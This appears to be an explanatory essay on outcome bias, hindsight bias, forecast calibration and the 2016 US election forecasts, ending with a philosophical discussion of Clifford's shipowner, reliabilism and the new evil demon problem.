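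A patient who becomes this much more suspicious after one failure is reasoning correctly, but should also count the surgeon's successes. If the surgeon has failed in three operations out of ten, the chance that the surgeon is careful is 48%, almost where it started, because a 30% failure rate is midway between the rates of the two kinds of surgeon. Someone who had heard only about the three failures would put the chance at 11%. Forecasters can be misjudged in the same way, because their misses often get more attention than their hits.

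The success rates must also apply to similar patients. If careful surgeons accepted the difficult cases that others turned away, and so succeeded only 60% of the time, a failure would not be evidence of carelessness.

Now suppose the judge has read the surgeon's notes, watched the preparation and the operation, and knows that the surgeon was careful. Careful surgeons fail one time in five, and this operation failed. The failure should not change the judge's assessment of the surgeon. If the judge was only 99% sure that the surgeon was careful, one failure should lower that to 98%.

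Hershey and Baron, who had demonstrated outcome bias themselves, later complained that others were too quick to find it. Lipshitz's *Judgment by Outcomes* (1995) reports that Hershey and Baron's *Judgment by outcomes* (1992) criticized this research for failing to show that judging by outcomes is a bias. Patients who trust a surgeon less after a failure may just be doing the calculation above. Blank and colleagues, who cite the 1992 paper, say that the word "bias" is justified to the extent that people give the outcome too much weight compared with other information about the decision.

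Lipshitz replied that Hershey and Baron's argument was a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent". An example of this fallacy is concluding that it must have rained because rain makes the street wet and the street is wet, when a street cleaner might have wet it. The objection works against anyone who concludes that a surgeon who failed is probably careless just because careless surgeons fail more often. If 95% of surgeons were careful, there would still be a 90% chance that a surgeon who failed once was careful. But the objection doesn't work against someone who uses Bayes's rule, which takes account of how many surgeons are careful and how often careful and careless surgeons fail.

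Lipshitz also argued that psychologists can study how people judge by outcomes without first settling whether doing so is a bias. This is reasonable if the aim is to describe behaviour, but we have to settle the question before we can call people who judge this way mistaken.

### Hindsight bias

Someone who accepts that the risk of death was 8%, but still rates the physician lower because the man died, shows outcome bias. If they instead decide after the death that the risk must have looked much higher than 8%, they may be showing *hindsight bias*. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, define this as believing that an event is more predictable after it becomes known than before. For example, a voter who gave a candidate a 60% chance of winning may remember it as 80% once the candidate has won. Roese and Vohs explain that, besides distorting memory, hindsight bias can affect people's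 beliefs about how likely the event was and how well they can predict things.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated the effect in 1975. He described situations to people, told some of them the outcome, and asked them to guess what probability people who didn't know the outcome would have given it. Their guesses were higher than the probabilities those people actually gave.

In court, this could make a reasonable level of precaution look negligent. Wittlin describes an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) in which most people playing members of a town committee decided against certain precautions to protect a property from floods. Other people played jurors and learned that a flood had damaged the property. Most of them found the town negligent for not taking the precautions.

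The two biases can strengthen each other, because someone who thinks a death was easy to foresee will also think worse of the decision that led to it. But in the Olympics survey by Blank and colleagues, the biases seemed to work separately. People rated the choice of London more highly if they thought the Games had gone well, and also if they thought the success had been foreseeable, but the first effect did not depend on the second.

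The philosopher Brian Hedden defends much of this behaviour in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019). He argues that learning what happened can rationally change our view of what people should have expected. One reason is that an outcome is a clue to what evidence they had. Jurors in a railway case may read a long file about a dangerous stretch of track, but an employee who has worked there for years has seen things the file leaves out. Evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, so if a train came off the track, the employee is more likely to have seen signs of danger.

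Hedden's other reason applies even when the judge has all the evidence, because people can be unsure what their evidence supports. He imagines someone analysing data on a chemical and a rare cancer who can't remember how to write one step of the formula. One way of writing it gives an exposed person a 99.9% chance of cancer, and the other gives 0.1%. If the analyst thinks both are equally likely to be right and then learns that an exposed person got the cancer, the analyst should become 99.9% confident that the first is right, and so that the original data supported the higher figure all along.

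Bronfman's *Rationality in Hindsight* reaches a similar conclusion about less mathematical judgments. A basketball fan has studied everything known about whether a star player will stay in Cleveland or move to Miami, and concludes that the evidence favours Cleveland. Bronfman compares good reasoning to an expert lawyer who has read the same texts as we have but understands them better. Learning that this lawyer was confident of a conclusion should make us more confident of it too. Likewise, if the fan supposes that perfect reasoning would favour Cleveland, the fan should be more confident that the player will stay. So if the player goes to Miami, this is some evidence that perfect reasoning would not have favoured Cleveland.

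Suppose the fan is 80% sure that the evidence made Cleveland 70% likely, and thinks there is a 20% chance that it made Miami 70% likely instead. After the move to Miami, the fan's 80% should fall to 63%, which is (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7). The prediction was still probably reasonable, but the fan has less reason to insist that it was.

One objection is that a perfectly rational judge would already know what any body of evidence supports, so learning the outcome wouldn't change their verdict. Hedden answers with an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which someone proves a theorem correctly and then learns that their coffee contained a drug that causes unnoticed mistakes in 99% of people. Even a flawless reasoner shouldn't stay certain of the proof. In any case, jurors and hospital reviewers do make mistakes in reasoning, and it makes sense for them to allow for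 that.

Hedden doesn't claim that hindsight bias is always rational, since people may revise their opinions too much or do so to protect their self-esteem. Gerken (2024) replies in *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias* that psychologists often already recognise Hedden's points and design their studies around them, and that ample evidence for both biases remains. In the roulette experiment, for example, participants knew the odds, so they could learn nothing from the result about what the man knew or what his evidence supported.

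### When judging by outcomes is a mistake

An outcome helps us judge someone's rationality only by revealing things we don't already know, such as what information the person had, how strongly it supported the choice, and how the person reasoned from it. Judging by outcomes is a mistake when the outcome changes our opinion more than this evidence justifies. If we already know all of these things, the outcome shouldn't change our opinion at all.

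After one failure, lowering the chance that the surgeon is careful from 50% to 33% is correct. The failure is relevant, but lowering the chance to 10% would be an overreaction. In the 1988 experiment, a participant who believed the description had no reason to lower the physician's rating at all. Participants couldn't tell from the description exactly how much the man valued five more years of life, but they couldn't tell from his death during the operation either.

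Courts have disagreed about how to apply this kind of test. In *Sherrod v. Berry*, a case that Wittlin discusses, an American police officer shot and killed a driver who had reached into his coat. The officer said the driver had moved quickly, as if going for a weapon, but other witnesses disputed this and the driver turned out to be unarmed. In 1988 a majority of the appeal judges ruled that the lack of a weapon was irrelevant, because jurors must not have more information than the officer had. The dissenting judges thought it could help the jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer. On Wittlin's account the dissenters had a point, since an unarmed driver is less likely to have moved as if reaching for a weapon. If a clear film had shown the jury everything the officer could see, the lack of a weapon would have added little or nothing.

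## Forecasts of the 2016 US election that missed

Election forecasters publish their beliefs as numbers, whereas a jury has to infer what a police officer believed. Donald Trump won the US presidency on 8 November 2016, although the best-known forecasters had all made Hillary Clinton the favourite. FiveThirtyEight, a site run by the statistician Nate Silver, gave Trump a 28.6% chance in its final forecast, as The Independent reported that day. The Princeton Election Consortium, run by the neuroscientist Sam Wang, gave him about 1%.

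Princeton gave Trump a 1% chance by its usual figure and 7% by its revised one. Two days before the vote, in *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability* (2016), Wang wrote that the site had put Clinton's chance at 98–99% for some time, but that a more cautious assumption would lower it to 95%. On election morning, in *Final Projections 2016*, he adopted that assumption and gave Clinton 93% rather than 95%, because her lead in the polls had also shrunk a little. After the election, in *Looking ahead* (2016), he still referred to "the 99% probability here".

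### Scoring the forecasts

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI system that makes predictions, writes it as (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 1. The score for a series of forecasts is the average of their individual scores.

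| Forecast | Trump's chance | Score after Trump's win | Score if Clinton had won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| FiveThirtyEight | 29% | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Princeton, revised | 7% | 0.86 | 0.005 |
| Princeton, usual figure | 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 |

The coin toss did best, but the mathematician Niall MacKay (2025) points out in *Who has the best probabilities?* that someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25. That person would have given Trump a 50% chance even if every poll had put Clinton 20 points ahead.

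If Trump's true chance was 29%, FiveThirtyEight's expected score was 0.21 (0.29 × 0.504 + 0.71 × 0.084), compared with 0.25 for the coin toss and 0.28 for Princeton's 1%. The forecast closest to the true chance has the best expected score, so the coin toss was better than FiveThirtyEight's forecast only if Trump's true chance was above 39.5%, the midpoint between 29% and 50%.

Other measures rank the forecasters differently. BuzzFeed News' *Grading The 2016 Election Forecasts* counted the states each forecaster called correctly. Wang came first with 46 and the District of Columbia, while FiveThirtyEight got 45. A correct call counts the same whether its probability was 51% or 99%. The cartoonist Scott Adams got the winner right, but *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (Gelman, Hullman and colleagues, 2020) reports that he gave a 98% chance of Trump winning in a landslide.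 Trump won with fewer votes than Clinton, which was not a landslide, so Adams's forecast gets a Brier score of 0.96.

The result is evidence for FiveThirtyEight's model over Princeton's. FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 29% chance and Princeton gave him 1%, so the likelihood ratio is 29 to 1. Someone who had thought the two models equally credible should now be about 97% confident in FiveThirtyEight's, assuming one of the two is right. With Princeton's revised 7%, the ratio is about 4 to 1 and the confidence about 81%. If Clinton had won, the ratio would have been 99 to 71 in favour of Princeton's 1% forecast, raising that person's confidence in Princeton's model only from 50% to 58%.

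A likelihood ratio only compares two models, so the better one may still be poor. A model that gave Trump an 87% chance of winning would have had three times the likelihood of FiveThirtyEight's, even if it had been based only on a count of yard signs.

### Polling errors that move together

The two sites had much the same polls but differed mainly in how strongly they expected polling errors in different states to be correlated. A candidate who must win three states, with a 20% chance in each, has an overall chance of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, if the polling errors are unrelated. If the errors are identical, so that the candidate wins either all three states or none, the overall chance is 20%.

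Polling errors are partly correlated across states, because a method that misses certain voters in one state will probably miss similar voters in another. Simply Statistics' *Not all forecasters got it wrong* (2016) explained the day after the election that several upsets together are therefore much more likely than the product of their separate chances.

Wang's model allowed for shared errors. It first used state polls to estimate the chances in each of 56 contests and combined these into a distribution of electoral votes, which decide the presidency. It then calculated how far all the polls would have to move in the same direction to produce a tie. On 6 November this distance was 2.6 percentage points in Clinton's favour. Finally, it estimated how likely the polls were to share an error that large. For this, Wang used a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which allows for more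 extreme errors than a bell curve and left him only one number to choose, the typical size of the shared error.

With a lead of 2.6 points, his formula gives these results:

| Assumed size of the shared error | Clinton's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 99% |
| 0.8 points | 98% |
| 1.1 points | 95% |
| 4 points | 72% |

Wang had assumed an error of less than one point. In December 2016 he wrote on the Princeton Election Consortium's site that FiveThirtyEight's uncertainty corresponded to about four points, although both sites had Clinton ahead by similar margins. With a four-point error, his formula gives a probability very close to FiveThirtyEight's 71%.

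Votamatic (2016) gives the same explanation. FiveThirtyEight trusted the polls less, which pulled Clinton's chance back towards 50%, but its reading of them wasn't fundamentally more pro-Trump. Simply Statistics partly disagrees, finding that FiveThirtyEight's adjustments moved the polls about 1.5 points towards Trump on average. Either way, the assumed error can account for nearly all of the gap between 72% and 99%.

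Natalie Jackson's forecast for HuffPost had a similar problem. In an article for the Center for Politics, Jackson recalls giving Clinton an 84% chance of winning in early October and 98% on election day. The model assumed that polls become more accurate as an election approaches, so its uncertainty shrank every day, even while some polls showed the race getting closer. Jackson had resisted adding other sources of error because estimating them seemed subjective, but leaving them out amounted to assuming they were zero.

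### Bad luck, error or irrationality?

According to Gelman and colleagues, the polls in some midwestern states overestimated Clinton's support by several points, partly because they included too many highly educated voters and didn't adjust for this. All the forecasters who relied on those polls inherited the mistake. Those who handled the polls sensibly made a factual error. If Trump's chance really was 29%, as FiveThirtyEight estimated, then FiveThirtyEight just had bad luck, since events with that probability happen more than a quarter of the time.

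Princeton's 1% is harder to defend. Wang had found an average error of only 0.6 points over the previous six presidential elections, but six is a very small sample. If polls fail badly in one election out of ten, there is still a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of six elections in a row without a bad failure. Six good elections therefore couldn't justify anything like 99% confidence that the next one would be good too.

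In *Looking ahead*, Wang later wrote that he had underestimated the shared error by a factor of five. In December he added that "the mistake was mine, in July", when he set up the model and thought this number was a minor detail. We couldn't have learned from the result alone that he had given so little thought to the number his confidence depended on.

An explanation written after the result may also be biased by hindsight. The estimate of a factor of five rests heavily on one election, which can't establish how large polling errors usually are. Wang's comments on 6 November are better evidence, because he didn't yet know who would win. He already described choosing the number as "an exercise in judgment, to put it mildly", and accepted that 1.1 points was more reasonable. But he declined to change the site's calculation so late, writing that it "would not be kosher", so the site went on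 showing a probability that he thought too high. Such a rule is sensible because forecasters who adjust their models at the last minute can steer them towards the answer they expect.

Wang could offer two defences. He wrote that he could find no precedent for a five-point error across all the states. He also said that he aimed to help activists decide where to work, and that the presidential race was "basically settled" whether Clinton's chance was 91% or 99%, which would have given him little reason to refine the number. But with a four-point error her chance was 72% and the race wasn't settled, so his advice depended on the number he had treated as a detail.

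A survey researcher replied to Wang's *Looking ahead* that the polls' error had been within the historical range, though at the high end. If so, the evidence for a larger allowance for polling error was available before the election, and overlooking it was a fault in reasoning. Princeton's 1% would then be mildly irrational, in addition to the error it shared with everyone else. The 1% was badly formed even if the revised 7% was exactly right and Trump's win was bad luck for anyone who believed that figure.

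FiveThirtyEight's forecast might also have been badly formed and looked good only by luck. Before the vote, Wang argued that its model had so many uncertain parts that it understated any frontrunner's chances. A forecaster who moves every probability towards 50% will look wise after each upset. Silver told WNYC Studios that the polls had shown a competitive race and that Clinton was weak in the Electoral College, which is at least a specific reason for caution. We would need to see many of his forecasts to find out whether he was generally too cautious.

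### How many forecasts it takes

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking this takes longer than one might expect. Gelman and colleagues consider ten independent events, each with a forecast of 70%. The standard error, which measures how much the observed rate typically varies by chance, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 14 percentage points. If five to nine of the events happen, the result is consistent with good calibration.

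A forecaster needs 84 forecasts of 70% for a ten-point gap to equal two standard errors (4 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.1²), the usual threshold for taking a difference seriously. Even then, if the events really happen 60% of the time, the test will miss the gap in about half of cases. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 170 forecasts. Presidential elections happen every four years, so 84 of them would take 336 years.

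*Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) compares forecasters with a pundit who guesses by tossing a coin. A forecaster who is right 75% of the time, as FiveThirtyEight was over four elections, has only a 37.5% chance of being ahead of the pundit after one election. That chance takes 24 elections, or 96 years, to reach 95%. For a forecaster who is right 55% of the time, reaching 95% takes 2,236 years.

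Forecasters also predict the result in each state, but their errors in different states can be related. If the polls are wrong in the same direction everywhere, a forecaster who misses one close state will probably miss others. Under a formula given by Grimmer and colleagues, if the correlation between correct calls in any two states is 0.2, then 50 state forecasts in one election provide about as much information about accuracy as five independent forecasts.

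Gelman and colleagues report that in FiveThirtyEight's political forecasts, events given a 20% chance happened 14% of the time and events given an 80% chance happened 88% of the time. These figures imply that its probabilities were too close to 50%, so the 29% chance it gave Trump may have been a little high. But the record is hard to interpret because its hundreds of thousands of predictions repeat the same contests day after day and come from only a few election years.

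Gelman and colleagues also suggest that a forecaster might be too cautious on purpose, because a bold forecast that fails can damage a reputation more than a bold success improves it. But the media often forgive bold failures. Wang appeared in the New York Times explaining the polls after his forecast had failed, and Adams celebrated reaching 100,000 followers on Twitter.

### Skill in forecasting tournaments

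Forecasting tournaments get around the shortage of elections by asking many people the same large set of questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the best-known one, which the American intelligence research agency IARPA sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The organisers tracked everyone's accuracy and identified people, such as the superforecasters, who did substantially better than the baselines.

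*Foresight Arena* (2026) collects results from 2024 in which superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 on a set of questions about real events, and members of the public had 0.121. The difference of 0.025 is as large as the amount by which an otherwise perfect forecaster's score would worsen from being 16 percentage points off on every question.

A good score in one tournament doesn't prove that someone has lasting skill. MacKay compares a forecaster who knows the true probabilities with one who is always ten points off, on events that each have a 50% chance of happening. The worse forecaster would win 16% of tournaments with 100 questions and 2% of those with 400.

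MacKay won his department's tournament for the 2010 football World Cup, in which colleagues gave probabilities for 64 matches. His lead was 0.002 over someone who had copied the bookmakers' odds. By his rule of thumb, a winner is almost certainly the best forecaster only with a lead of more than 0.02, so he concluded that he had probably been lucky. He did much worse in later tournaments, once his rivals started using data from the football authorities.

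Tournaments can also reward bad forecasting if only the winner gets a prize. A player in third place with a few matches left has nothing to lose by changing an honest 55% to 100%. MacKay therefore recommends collecting all the forecasts in advance.

Superforecasters' advantage may not carry over to unfamiliar subjects. Between 2021 and 2023, they and AI specialists predicted how well AI systems would do on tests such as MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Both groups underestimated the progress, and the results fell at the far end of the range they had thought possible. More recently, *AIA Forecaster* described a system whose accuracy on 322 questions couldn't be distinguished from that of superforecasters. The two may still have differed slightly. If two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by ten points, MacKay's method implies that 322 questions can reliably detect only score differences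 of about 0.01 or more.

### The limits of calibration

Even an unlimited supply of forecasts wouldn't settle everything. In 1982 the statistician A. P. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a coherent forecaster must expect to be calibrated. Dawid's forecasters are Bayesians, who start with probabilities for every possible sequence of events and revise them by Bayes's rule as they learn what happened. A forecaster who says 30% believes that rain is 30% likely that day, and so must expect rain on about 30% of the days with that forecast, and must be certain of this in the long run.

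The certainty comes from the forecaster's own starting probabilities, however bad they are. As *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) explains, such a forecaster can learn something about the weather from a poor record, but the record can never be a reason to change the forecasting method. Wang decided that his model was at fault, which this idealised forecaster can't do. Dawid wrote that the theorem had "destructive implications" for the theory of coherence.

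The result depends on learning each outcome before making the next forecast. Kadane and Lichtenstein showed in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (1982) that without this feedback, coherent forecasters expect to be calibrated on a group of similar events only if they regard the events as independent. State results on election night aren't independent. Someone who gives Clinton 70% in each of ten similar states, and thinks the polls are likely to be wrong in the same direction, should expect her to win either nearly all of them or rather few. Missing many states in one night therefore isn't necessarily a sign of incoherence or poor calibration.

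Gordon Belot's *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013) questions whether it can be rational to be so sure of one's own calibration. Any fixed method of forecasting snow would fail if it snowed whenever the forecast was below 50% and stayed clear whenever it was 50% or higher. Belot, a philosopher, proved that among all possible endless sequences of weather, those on which a given method succeeds form a negligible set in a topological sense. Dawid had answered an earlier version of this objection by noting that the forecaster gives the bad sequences a total probability of zero, but that answer relies on the very probabilities in doubt. Belot accepts that the problem is remote from practical statistics, and real weather doesn't respond to forecasts.

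Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the subject. A weather forecaster who chooses partly at random can bring the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies as close together as desired, whatever the weather does. The random choice prevents the weather from being arranged to defeat each forecast. The method needs only the record of past forecasts and outcomes, so someone who knows no meteorology could use it. The added randomness does, however, make the individual predictions less accurate.

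Foster and Hart (2023) give a simpler example, in which it rains every second day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first helps people decide when to carry an umbrella. Their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart therefore recommend testing expertise by the Brier score, which measures both calibration and how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. MacKay warns that Brier scores from different sets of questions aren't fairly comparable, since some events are easier to predict than others. Forecasting rain in a desert, for example, earns a good score with very little skill.

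### Checking a forecast before the result

Checking what else a model implies can sometimes reveal a badly formed forecast before the outcome is known. Gelman and colleagues did this in September 2020 with FiveThirtyEight's model, which implied that if Trump won California, he would still have a 30% chance of losing the election. California leans so strongly towards the Democrats that Trump could hardly have won it except in a national landslide. They concluded that the model linked the states too weakly.

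Grimmer and colleagues are less hopeful about this kind of criticism. They accept that it can eliminate implausible forecasts, but think disputes between serious forecasters usually depend on judgments that only results could settle. The California example is stronger than most because two parts of the same model fit badly together, and a critic can see this without knowing who will win.

Gelman and his co-authors also found a problem in their own forecast for *The Economist*, which at one point gave Joe Biden a 99% chance of winning the popular vote. That seemed too high to them. When they investigated, they found mistakes in the code and strengthened the links between states, and Biden's chance fell to 98%. Biden won the popular vote, but the likelihood ratio between the two forecasts was only 99 to 98, so his win could not have revealed the mistakes.

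## A self-deceived shipowner and a deceived thinker

Gelman and his co-authors found the mistakes in their forecast by examining how they had produced it, without waiting for the election. The English mathematician W. K. Clifford wanted people to judge all beliefs this way. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), he describes a shipowner about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. The owner knows that the ship is old, was not very well built and has often needed repairs. He has begun to doubt that it is seaworthy and thinks perhaps he should have it overhauled, which would be expensive. But he reminds himself that it has always come home safely, trusts Providence to protect the families on board, and stops suspecting the builders. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean and he collects the insurance.

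Clifford holds the owner guilty of the passengers' deaths because his evidence gave him "no right to believe" that the ship was safe. Clifford then changes the story so that the ship is sound and makes this voyage and many others safely. He thinks the owner is just as guilty, and has merely not been "found out".

This is a moral judgment, and some people will feel that an owner whose passengers all arrive is less guilty than one whose passengers drown. The matching claim about rationality is easier to accept. The owner reasoned the same way from the same evidence in both versions, so his reasoning was equally bad. Even 20 safe voyages would not have shown that the ship was safe. A ship with a 5% chance of sinking on each voyage has a 36% chance of surviving 20 in a row (0.95²⁰), and this ship was younger when she made hers. If the risk was 5%, 19 out of 20 owners who reasoned like this would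 see their ships arrive and might never learn that they had reasoned badly.

A century later, the philosophers Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen described almost the opposite case in *Justification, Truth, and Coherence* (1983), in which a powerful demon or malevolent scientist has secretly made our perception, memory and inference unreliable. Graham gives the version philosophers now usually discuss in *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*. Norma walks around a park and forms true beliefs about what she sees. Vicki has exactly the same experiences and thoughts, but she is floating in a vat of nutrients while a computer feeds her the appearance of a park. Nearly everything she believes about her surroundings is false, and she can't find this out.

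The owner of the sound ship is irrational because he formed his belief badly, even though it was true. Vicki is in error, since she forms her beliefs well but they are false. This isn't bad luck in the strict sense, although people might call her unlucky. She misjudged the risk of being in a vat, which she would put close to zero.

### The shipowner's coherence

Once the shipowner has persuaded himself, his beliefs and goals fit together. He wants the emigrants to arrive, believes the ship will get them there, and lets it sail. If rationality were only coherence at a given moment, he would be perfectly rational as he watched the ship leave.

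He may have been incoherent earlier. Suppose that for a while he believed he ought to have the ship overhauled but didn't intend to do it. He could end this conflict either by deciding to overhaul her or by ceasing to believe that he ought to. Kiesewetter and Worsnip explain that philosophers disagree about whether coherence allows both solutions. Let B stand for believing that one ought to do something, I for intending to do it, and R for "rationality requires". The two readings are then:

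- Narrow scope: B → R(I). Anyone who has the belief must form the intention.
- Wide scope: R(B → I). Nobody may have the belief without the intention, but giving up the belief is also allowed.

The shipowner gave up his inconvenient belief about what he ought to do, which the narrow reading forbids. But that reading has the ugly consequence that if Ava, an environmental activist, comes to believe that she ought to extinguish all human life, rationality requires her to intend to do so. The wide reading lets her drop the belief instead, but it also permits what the shipowner did. Some of its defenders therefore add separate rules about what people may base their attitudes on. Such a rule could forbid someone to give up a belief about what they ought to do just because they don't want to do it.

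Kiesewetter and Worsnip say something similar about wishful thinking. Its irrationality can lie in the process that produced the belief, rather than in the wish, the belief, their combination or their order. Someone might hope that a ship is safe, commission a thorough survey, and then believe that it is safe because it passed. This person has the same wish and belief as Clifford's owner, in the same order, but has done nothing wrong, whereas Clifford's owner reached his belief by a faulty process.

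A defender of coherence could reply that people's beliefs should also fit together over time. The owner lost his doubts without learning anything new, which someone who revised beliefs by Bayes's rule wouldn't do. On this view, the owner is irrational, but the defender has to give up the idea that we can assess people's rationality from their attitudes at a single moment. Some philosophers, including Hedden, deny that there are any requirements on how beliefs at different times fit together.

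The way a belief was formed doesn't permanently settle whether it is rational to hold, either. Laurier notes in *In Search of Objective Agent Rationality* that a person may be rational in holding a belief that they were irrational to acquire. If the owner had the ship surveyed the day before she sailed and she passed, he could rationally go on believing she was seaworthy, even though he first believed it because it was comforting.

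### Structural and substantive rationality

Many philosophers now distinguish *structural rationality*, or coherence, from *substantive rationality*, which is responding properly to reasons, including evidence. We can often recognise structural irrationality from a person's attitudes alone. In Kiesewetter and Worsnip's example, Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate but that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief is unreasonable, but can agree that he shouldn't hold both.

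Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, argue that following one's evidence and having consistent beliefs are two separate kinds of rationality. Tom believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly. He has tried to fly several times and failed, so he also believes that he can't. His brother Tim shares the first two beliefs and concludes that he can fly. Tim is less rational than Tom in one way, since two of his beliefs go against his evidence and only one of Tom's does. But Tim is more rational in another way, because his beliefs are consistent, while Tom's became inconsistent when he accepted that he can't fly, as his evidence supports.

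The persuaded shipowner resembles Tim. His attitudes fit together, but he reached them by disregarding evidence.

The philosopher John Broome, in *Reasons and rationality*, doesn't accept that "substantive rationality" is a kind of rationality. He imagines someone who ought to turn left but has strong, misleading evidence for turning right. If rationality meant doing what one has most reason to do, turning left would be rational for this person, despite their firm and well-supported belief that they should turn right. Broome thinks only a philosopher would call that rational.

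His other argument is that rationality depends only on the mind. Suppose a homeowner fills in an insurance form and pays the premium but doesn't notice that the policy covers only metal, tile or slate roofs. The roof is cedar, so the house isn't insured. If the homeowner never finds out, their mind is just as it would have been with a valid policy. They are equally rational in both cases, but they have insured the house, as they had reason to do, only if the policy is valid.

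Fogal and Worsnip can answer the first argument by distinguishing reasons that depend on the facts from reasons that depend on the evidence. They describe two versions of the case of the drinker who mistakes petrol for gin and tonic. In the first, the drinker has ordered a gin and tonic, and a barman has served a liquid that looks and smells like one. In the second, the liquid looks and smells like petrol and is in a mechanic's garage. The facts favour not drinking in both cases, but in the first the evidence favours drinking. If substantive rationality means responding to evidence, Broome's misled person is rational to turn right.

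This also helps with the second argument. *Rationality and Supervenience* (2020) argues that Broome hasn't shown that people who understand rationality as responding to reasons must consider someone like Vicki less rational than Norma. Vicki is like the drinker in the bar, while the shipowner is closer to the one in the garage.

Niko Kolodny disagrees with Broome and, by Broome's account, denies that there are any requirements of coherence as such. On this view, people who believe and intend what their reasons support will have consistent attitudes anyway, so incoherence is only a sign that some of their attitudes don't match their reasons. An objection is that reasons often permit more than one option. The shopper who doesn't intend to get on the bike may have reasons that permit either going shopping or staying at home, and so either riding or not. Each of the shopper's attitudes is then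 permissible by itself, but the combination still seems irrational.

Philosophers on all sides of this dispute can criticize the shipowner. Kolodny can say that he ignored his reasons, Worsnip that he was substantively irrational, and Broome that he formed the belief by a process that rationality prohibits. Only someone who looks solely for conflicts among his present attitudes has to find him faultless.

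### Reliabilism

The success view has a counterpart in the theory of knowledge called *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman set out an influential version in 1979. Reliabilism explains why careful observation is a good way to form beliefs and wishful thinking is a bad one.

Reliabilists judge a belief by how reliably the process behind it produces true beliefs, so they can fault the shipowner even if the ship arrives. But their judgment depends on how they describe that process. If 98 out of 100 emigrant ships arrive safely, an owner who always believes that his ship will arrive is right 98% of the time without inspecting any of them. To fault him, a reliabilist must describe the process more narrowly, perhaps as dismissing specific warnings about a ship because repairs would be expensive.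 Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing the right description the "generality problem".

Vicki's case raises a different difficulty. Lehrer and Cohen's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Norma's beliefs about the park are justified.
2. Vicki has the same experiences as Norma and reasons from them in the same way, so her beliefs are equally justified.
3. The processes that produce Vicki's beliefs are not reliable.
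4. Therefore, a belief can be justified without coming from a reliable process.

Most of the dispute is about the second step. Lehrer and Cohen support it by describing justification as an evaluation of "how well one has pursued one's epistemic goals", which are to believe truths and avoid errors. Vicki has pursued these goals as well as anyone could in her position.

Philosophers call the case "new" to distinguish it from Descartes' demon, which raised doubts about whether we know anything. They all agree that Vicki doesn't know she is in a park, but they disagree about whether her beliefs are justified.

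In Lehrer and Cohen's own coherence theory, a belief is "personally" justified if it is probable given everything else the person accepts, including what they accept about their own reliability. It is "verifically" justified if it would still be probable after removing all the person's false assumptions. Vicki has personal but not verific justification.

On this theory, the shipowner need not also be rational, even though his belief is highly probable given his trust in the builders and in Providence. Lehrer counts only what a person accepts in order to gain truth and avoid error, and the owner accepted these things to stop worrying. So even a coherence theorist can judge him irrational only by considering why he accepted what he did.

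### Is the deceived thinker justified or only excused?

Some reliabilists deny that Vicki's beliefs are justified, which Graham calls the "heroic" response. They argue that justification is supposed to lead to truth and knowledge, and Vicki's way of forming beliefs leads her to neither. But they usually grant that she is *rational* to believe what she does. They think the case seems persuasive because many philosophers use "justified" and "rational" interchangeably. This response may save reliabilism as a theory of justification, but it requires giving up on judging Vicki's rationality by her results.

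Other reliabilists argue that her beliefs are justified because the same processes would be reliable somewhere else. In 1986 Goldman proposed that the processes should be reliable in "normal worlds", those with the general features we believe ours to have. He abandoned this two years later, partly because of an example he credited to Cohen, in which the people of another world detect "clairvoyance waves" as accurately as we detect light. Their clairvoyant beliefs seem justified, even though clairvoyance isn't reliable in normal worlds.

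Ernest Sosa suggested that Vicki's beliefs are justified in one sense because they come from abilities that are reliable in the world of whoever calls them justified. Clairvoyants are then right when they call their own beliefs justified. But as Graham points out, we are wrong when we call the same beliefs justified, which is hard to accept.

Timothy Williamson gives a more radical answer. He thinks that only knowledge is justified belief, so Vicki's beliefs are unjustified, but she has an excuse for holding them. The distinction between justification and excuse is familiar from ethics. Breaking a window to rescue a child is justified. Someone who takes a stranger's coat because it looks just like their own has done something they shouldn't have, but isn't to blame.

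Williamson distinguishes three norms. The primary norm is to believe only what one knows. The secondary norm is to be the kind of person who generally follows the primary norm, and the tertiary norm is to do what such a person would do in the same situation. Vicki breaks the primary norm but follows the tertiary one. Williamson argues that following the tertiary norm doesn't justify a belief, because some people follow it and still have beliefs that seem clearly unjustified. Dykstra, in *What is the tertiary norm of belief?*, replies that these people don't count as following the norm once we state it carefully, so Williamson needs another reason to call Vicki merely excused.

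Suppose Vicki has a neighbour, also in a vat, who believes whatever is most comforting and ignores any experience that suggests otherwise. Nearly all of their beliefs about their surroundings are false, so we can't tell the two apart by counting true beliefs. But Vicki is still the better thinker, and her advantage, whatever we call it, doesn't depend on her success.

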